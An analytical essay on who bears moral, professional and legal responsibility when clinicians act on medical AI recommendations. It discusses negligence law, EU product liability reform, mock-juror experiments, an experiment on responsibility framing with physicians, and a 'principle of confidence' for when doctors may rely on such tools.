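Having clinicians review recommendations beforehand wouldn't protect all 60 patients either. If clinicians caught 30% of the errors, 42 patients would still be harmed. Where patients would otherwise get no care, using the tool may be better even if it harms 60 of them. If 1% of patients would come to serious harm without the tool, 120 of the 12,000 would be harmed while the hospital waited for more evidence.

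By auditing earlier, a hospital can greatly reduce the number of serious harms that occur before an audit finds one, without doing more audits. If it audits all of the first 600 patients, and the harm shows quickly, it has the same 95% chance of finding one after about three serious harms instead of 60. It can then drop to auditing 5% of patients, which is still necessary to catch faults that appear later, such as after a scanner upgrade.

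## Who answers for the outcome?

An audit can show a hospital which tool to fix, but the patients it identifies will want an explanation, and some will need money. Ruth Hallam, whose lung collapsed after a biopsy she didn't need, may want both, but it isn't obvious whom she should ask.

When people say that a doctor is responsible for a decision made with AI, they may mean that the doctor deserves blame if it goes badly (*moral responsibility*), has to explain and justify it to the patient and to the bodies that can discipline doctors (*professional accountability*), or has to compensate the patient (*legal liability*). These can fall on different people. If Ruth's radiologist had forty seconds for her scan, the managers who set that pace may deserve most of the blame, while the radiologist has to explain the report to the medical regulator and the hospital pays the compensation.

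Software developers face little professional accountability. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that professional regulation can stop bad doctors from practising, but that nothing comparable exists for the companies that write the software. A device regulator can take a product off the market, but an engineer who ignored reports of mismatched nodules has no professional licence that could be revoked.

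State medical boards license and discipline doctors in the United States. An April 2024 policy from their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that results, according to Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* The Federation accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to interpret it and justify what they did. This is reasonable for Ruth's scan, since a radiologist doesn't need to understand a neural network to explain why they didn't open last year's images. But holding physicians accountable for any harm goes too far if it includes harm from errors that no competent doctor would have caught. The policy doesn't settle who compensates the patient, which is a matter for the courts.

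### What negligence law asks

To win a negligence claim in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The dispute is usually over whether the doctor breached that duty. Canadian courts compare the doctor with a reasonable and prudent physician with similar training in similar circumstances, according to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*. English courts traditionally ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported the decision.

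None of these tests asks whether the AI was right. But the AI's accuracy affects whether the patient comes to harm, and therefore which decisions reach a court:

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Usually no claim, because the patient gets the right care. If a known complication occurs anyway, the clinician has a good defence. | If the patient comes to harm, the clinician may be liable for disregarding a warning that a reasonable doctor would have heeded. |
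| **AI wrong** | If the patient comes to harm, the clinician may be liable for an error that a reasonable doctor would have noticed. The AI's advice is not a defence by itself. | Usually no claim, because the override prevents the harm. If the clinician's own decision is also wrong, the court judges it in the usual way. |

A clinician deciding whether to override the AI doesn't know which row of the table applies. The court knows, but it is supposed to judge the decision by what the clinician could have known at the time. In Ruth's case, the AI was wrong and the radiologist followed it. An expert witness would probably say that a competent radiologist opens last year's scan before reporting growth, so Ruth has a good claim. If the software had given nothing but a 70% chance of malignancy, which the radiologist couldn't check, Ruth would find it harder to show that accepting it was negligent.

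What counts as reasonable may also change as AI spreads. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a transitional period in which using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* says courts could find doctors negligent for ignoring a tool once it is accurate and standard in their field. There is little case law. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

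### Why the claim tends to land on the doctor

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Under NHS England guidance, a healthcare professional must take the final decision. The clinician therefore takes on liability for a recommendation from software that other people designed, tested and bought, even if the clinician has little idea how the software reached it.

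Suppose Ruth lives in England and wants compensation. She could sue the developer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but software supplied without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product under the Act. Even if it did, the court would judge whether the product was defective when the developer supplied it, so a fault introduced by a later update wouldn't count. She could sue the developer for negligence instead, but she would have to trace her injury through an opaque system. She would find it much easier to show that a competent radiologist would have opened the old scan.

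If the radiologist were found at fault, the hospital would pay, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence (*vicarious liability*). The radiologist could ask the developer to contribute, but would find the developer's liability as hard to prove as Ruth did. The developer's contract may also rule out such a request.

Being named in the claim can harm the radiologist even if the hospital pays. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit can hurt a doctor both professionally and personally, and that a developer who never pays has no incentive to make its system better than profit requires. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians often feel responsible for their organisation's errors, and that some develop depression or anxiety afterwards. Normally they can at least learn from what went wrong, but this is harder when nobody can explain the AI's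 mistake.

The heat sink comparison fits some cases better than others. A radiologist who could have found the mismatch by opening one more scan had a good deal of control over what happened to Ruth, and it is fair to hold that radiologist responsible. In their later white paper, Lawton and colleagues make clear that clinicians should still bear some liability. They want developers and hospitals to share it, partly because those organizations are better placed than an individual doctor to fix a faulty system.

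Hospitals can also create the conditions for a doctor's mistake. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys a fast, accurate AI system, tells its physicians to check the output instead of assessing patients fully, and gives each of them more patients because checking is quicker. The physicians start to approve everything. If an approved recommendation injures a patient, the physician who signed it may take the blame for a workflow the clinic designed. Giorgetti and colleagues note that the AI Act's human oversight requirement doesn't allocate liability, but it makes the physician a supervisor, which can make liability more likely.

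A developer can do something similar by contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This is one case about one agreement, but it shows why a company might welcome a clinician in the loop even if the clinician catches few errors.

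In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for errors by products they require physicians to use. The case for this last demand is the strongest, because a doctor who can't decline a tool has less control over the risk. The "as intended" condition may weaken the liability protection, because if the instructions tell physicians to verify every output, a company can argue that any physician who missed an error didn't follow them.

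### The European Union's new product rules

The EU has rewritten its product liability law to make claims against developers easier. Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI, as a product however it is supplied. A patient must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that come from updates under its control. Courts can order it to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

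As adopted, the directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The old rules from 1985 were therefore still in force in the first week of December 2026, and they will continue to cover products sold earlier. The reform doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, as Lawton and colleagues point out in their white paper. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's law still governs those claims.

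Even the new rules may leave some patients without compensation, because an AI can be wrong without being defective. In its trial, the autonomous eye test missed about 13 of every 100 people with retinopathy. If one of them loses sight, the manufacturer can reply that the device performed as promised, and the clinic can reply that it used the device correctly. Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham that would help such a patient. Clinicians and developers would pool the risk through an insurance scheme for AI-related damage.

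### How mock jurors assign blame

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, who presented more than 1,300 people with two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had AI, whether the AI found the problem and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

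| Brain bleed that the radiologist missed | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed it | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found it | 73% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the chest case, where the missed abnormality was lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient toward a radiologist who had overridden a correct flag.

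Jurors have some reason to be harsher when the AI found the bleed. The flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again, and the software's detection of the bleed suggests that it was visible. But jurors see only the one flag the radiologist wrongly rejected. If four out of five flags are false alarms, as in the low-threshold example of a nodule reader, the same radiologist may have correctly rejected hundreds of others. Giving jurors the AI's error rate helps them take those correct rejections into account.

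Bernstein thinks telling jurors the AI's error rates helps radiologists because people otherwise assume that AI gets everything right. This explains the leniency toward radiologists who overrode a flag better than it explains the fall from 50% to 33% when the radiologist and the AI had agreed. Jurors who learned that the AI's negative results were seldom wrong may simply have thought it sensible to rely on them.

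Hindsight adds to the problem. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that once somebody points out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI flag makes this worse for the radiologist, because the AI had pointed out the abnormality before the harm occurred.

The radiologist's workflow matters to jurors too. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 participants, in which a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the mock jurors found fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it alone and then again with the AI's result.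 The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. Jurors seem to reward the extra effort, although trials with physicians haven't shown that judging first protects patients from bad advice. A hospital could therefore adopt the procedure because it looks careful in court.

### Following the AI and following standard care

Doctors can make plain mistakes, such as missing a bleed, but they also choose between treatments that each have merits. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 study in which US adults considered the case of a woman with ovarian cancer. Depending on the version, an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7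 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

Legal scholars had warned that the law favours standard care and would therefore punish doctors for following unusual AI advice. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

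| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Larger dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues' paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

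Every group gave the lowest rating to the physician who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose. This is understandable, since that physician went against both the AI and normal practice. More surprisingly, giving the standard dose when the AI recommended five times as much did not clearly improve a physician's rating. In 2020, US adults even rated a physician who did this slightly below one who followed the AI's advice and gave the larger dose.

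The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points among US adults in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. In the later experiment, the average rating for every decision was also above 4, the midpoint of the scale, which means people considered it more reasonable than not. The German physicians came from four academic hospitals and may be more comfortable with AI than the experts a court would choose.

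None of these mock jurors heard rival experts or deliberated, and most real malpractice claims settle before a jury decides them. Tobia and colleagues reply that lawyers settle with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' views matter even in cases that never reach a jury.

These experiments also asked people to judge a physician, so they could not blame the hospital. Bettelheim quotes researchers at Johns Hopkins University who conclude that people consistently see physicians as more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it or the regulators. The researchers attribute this to a perception that the human operator controls how the technology is used. If so, having an override button can make people blame a physician more, even if the hospital gives the physician no time to use it.

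### How fear of blame discourages overrides

Liability is a form of control after the fact, because courts act only after an injury, but doctors think about it before they act. Suppose a radiologist overrides 1,000 of the software's cancer warnings over several years and is right about 995 of them. The other five patients have a missed cancer and a warning on file. If all five cases reached a jury that behaved like Bernstein's participants, the radiologist would lose about four.

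If the radiologist instead sends all 1,000 people for a biopsy, no cancer is missed, but 995 people have a needless procedure. If one biopsy in ten causes a collapsed lung, about 100 people will have one. Each of them would struggle to prove that it was unreasonable to act on a cancer warning. The radiologist is therefore legally safer ordering biopsies that they believe will do more harm than good.

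Lawton and colleagues call this *algorithmic deference*. It differs from automation bias because the doctor has noticed the problem and follows the AI anyway, so training doctors to spot errors won't prevent it. In their mock consultations, one diabetes doctor felt "slightly under pressure" to start a patient on insulin and would probably have continued with lifestyle changes without the AI. The doctors in the study broadly agreed that they would be liable whatever the AI recommended. Some physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had similar worries about psychiatry, where a tool might flag a suicide risk that the doctor doubts after talking to the patient, and no scan could later show that the doctor's judgement was sound.

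Fear can also lead doctors to avoid AI, since a doctor who never opens a recommendation can't be accused of ignoring it. In the brain bleed case, 56% of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when it had found it. By those figures, if an AI flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds a radiologist missed, jurors would on average blame the radiologist more for a miss than if there were no AI. The AI should also reduce the number of misses, which may outweigh the added blame for each one, but a worried radiologist may not think so.

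Hospitals could make overriding less risky by storing the tool's current error rate with each flag, so that a jury learns how often such flags are wrong. The opinion article on the NHS claims recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that they give a reason other than the system having produced it. This would help a doctor who overrides for a good reason, provided the hospital asks doctors to explain acceptances as well as overrides.

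### Telling doctors who is responsible

Parsons and Rodman expect doctors to decide more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested a similar idea in an online experiment in China between December 2025 and January 2026. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

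Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. They gave a diagnosis and said how confident they were, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own. A control group did only this. The other physicians first read a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers, and saw prompts during the cases that reinforced it. One group was told that clinicians had full responsibility, and another that clinicians and developers shared it equally. In the group that Liu and Wu call "dynamic", reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

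| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Out of 240 | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% CI) | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 142 | – | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 60% | 143 | 0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 50% | 119 | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.38 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 72% | 172 | 12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.04 |

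Full responsibility made no detectable difference, which is weak evidence against the hope that doctors will check AI better if regulators hold them responsible for everything. It is weak because the interval includes effects of almost 10 points in either direction, and because a sentence on a screen is much less frightening than a lawsuit. Equal responsibility may have made physicians less accurate, and it clearly made their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Liu and Wu suggest that people try less hard when they share responsibility, but they didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt.

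Despite their apparent success, the reminders may not have made physicians more independent. Physicians who received them agreed with the AI more often than the control group did, and also changed their diagnoses more often. If GPT-5.2 was right in most of the disagreements, these physicians could have improved just by deferring to it more.

The equal-responsibility group's results make simple deference a less likely explanation. Like the physicians who got the reminders, those in this group agreed with the AI and revised their answers more often than the control group. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, yet the equal-responsibility group scored 22 points lower. All the groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's advice. If revising more often were enough to improve accuracy, both groups should have improved.

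Suppose a physician and an AI disagree in 100 cases, of which the AI is right in 60, the physician in 30 and neither in 10. A physician who switches to the AI's answer in 60 cases chosen at random gets about 48 right. One who switches in exactly the 60 cases where the AI is right gets 90. Both switched equally often, but only the second showed any judgement. However, a physician who always switches gets 60, so an improvement over the control group doesn't prove that a physician is judging well.

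To tell whether the reminders improved physicians' judgment or merely made them defer more, researchers would have to compare the groups separately on cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Better judgment should lead physicians to keep more of their own correct answers when the AI is wrong, while more deference should lead them to keep fewer. Liu and Wu planted no errors in the AI's advice, and their outcomes don't separate the two kinds of cases. The experiment was also small, and Liu and Wu warn that doctors may come to ignore the reminders, as they do other alerts.

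### When a doctor may trust the tool

A doctor can't recheck everything, so a fair liability rule has to specify how much checking is enough. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) borrow what they call the *principle of confidence* from the law on shared activities. Under this principle, a driver may assume that other drivers will obey the rules, and a surgeon may assume that the rest of the team is doing its job, without constantly checking. But if there are evident and concrete signs that someone is failing in their duty, the driver or surgeon is no longer justified in trusting them and must act to prevent harm.

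Under this principle, a doctor may normally rely on an AI tool that its designers have tested and certified. This reliance is presumed to be fair, so the doctor doesn't have to justify it. Clear signs of error create a *duty to contradict* the tool. A doctor may be liable for ignoring them, for example by using the tool for something it isn't certified to do, following a recommendation despite serious doubts, or accepting results that differ sharply from what the tool usually produces.

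The principle divides responsibility more fairly than the Federation's policy does. Verdicchio and Perin describe a tool for finding malformations in brain scans and list six parties who could cause it to miss one, including the doctor, the maker of the scanner, the programmers and the hospitals that supplied reference images. If the tool is a neural network, the people who choose its structure and training data join the list. It makes little sense for the doctor to answer for everyone's mistakes, or for nobody to answer because the list is long. The principle also connects with the idea of tracing here, since someone who understood the tool must be answerable for each part.

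Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge several difficulties with the principle. It assumes that AI is normally reliable, which they consider premature for some tools. It was also designed for people, who can be held to their own duties of care. And a doctor may have to check the AI's conclusion to notice a sign of error, work the principle was supposed to spare them.

They also make a large exception for tools so opaque that nobody can follow their reasoning. They think relying on such a tool would be imprudent, and that the doctor should make the diagnosis independently whether or not anything looks wrong. This exception would cover many image-reading tools, perhaps including Ruth's. They hope better explanations will let doctors stay alert to errors, which would bring these tools back within the principle. But explanations didn't measurably protect clinicians from the biased model in the study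 by Jabbour and colleagues.

Automation bias creates a more basic problem, because doctors who rely on a tool may miss signs that seem obvious to everyone else. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants mentioned without prompting that the AI was getting worse, although by the end it was always wrong. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians caught 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes were higher.

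The principle doesn't specify who a sign must be evident to, so a court has to decide. If the standard is a typical doctor using the tool, few signs will qualify, and doctors will seldom have a duty to contradict it. If the standard is an expert who examines the case after the patient has been harmed, hindsight will make almost every sign look obvious, and the doctor will become a liability sink again.

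It would work better if hospitals and developers agreed on the signs in advance and made sure doctors saw them. Ruth's hospital could list a mismatch between the positions of the two nodules, a poor image, or a patient from a group on which nobody has tested the tool, and the software could display a warning whenever one of these applied. A radiologist would have to answer for ignoring the warning, and the hospital for failing to set it up. The hospital's monitoring could also add new signs. Once its safety staff had found three more mismatched nodules since the scanner upgrade and told the radiologists, they could not reasonably trust a report of growth without opening the old scan.

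However, some errors give the radiologist no sign that anything is wrong, such as when the software fails to mark a nodule that the radiologist also overlooks. Under current negligence law, a court would still ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the nodule. If courts adopted the principle of confidence and accepted that the radiologist could rely on the software, the patient would have to claim against the manufacturer instead. The manufacturer might answer that its product misses nodules no more often than stated in its instructions.
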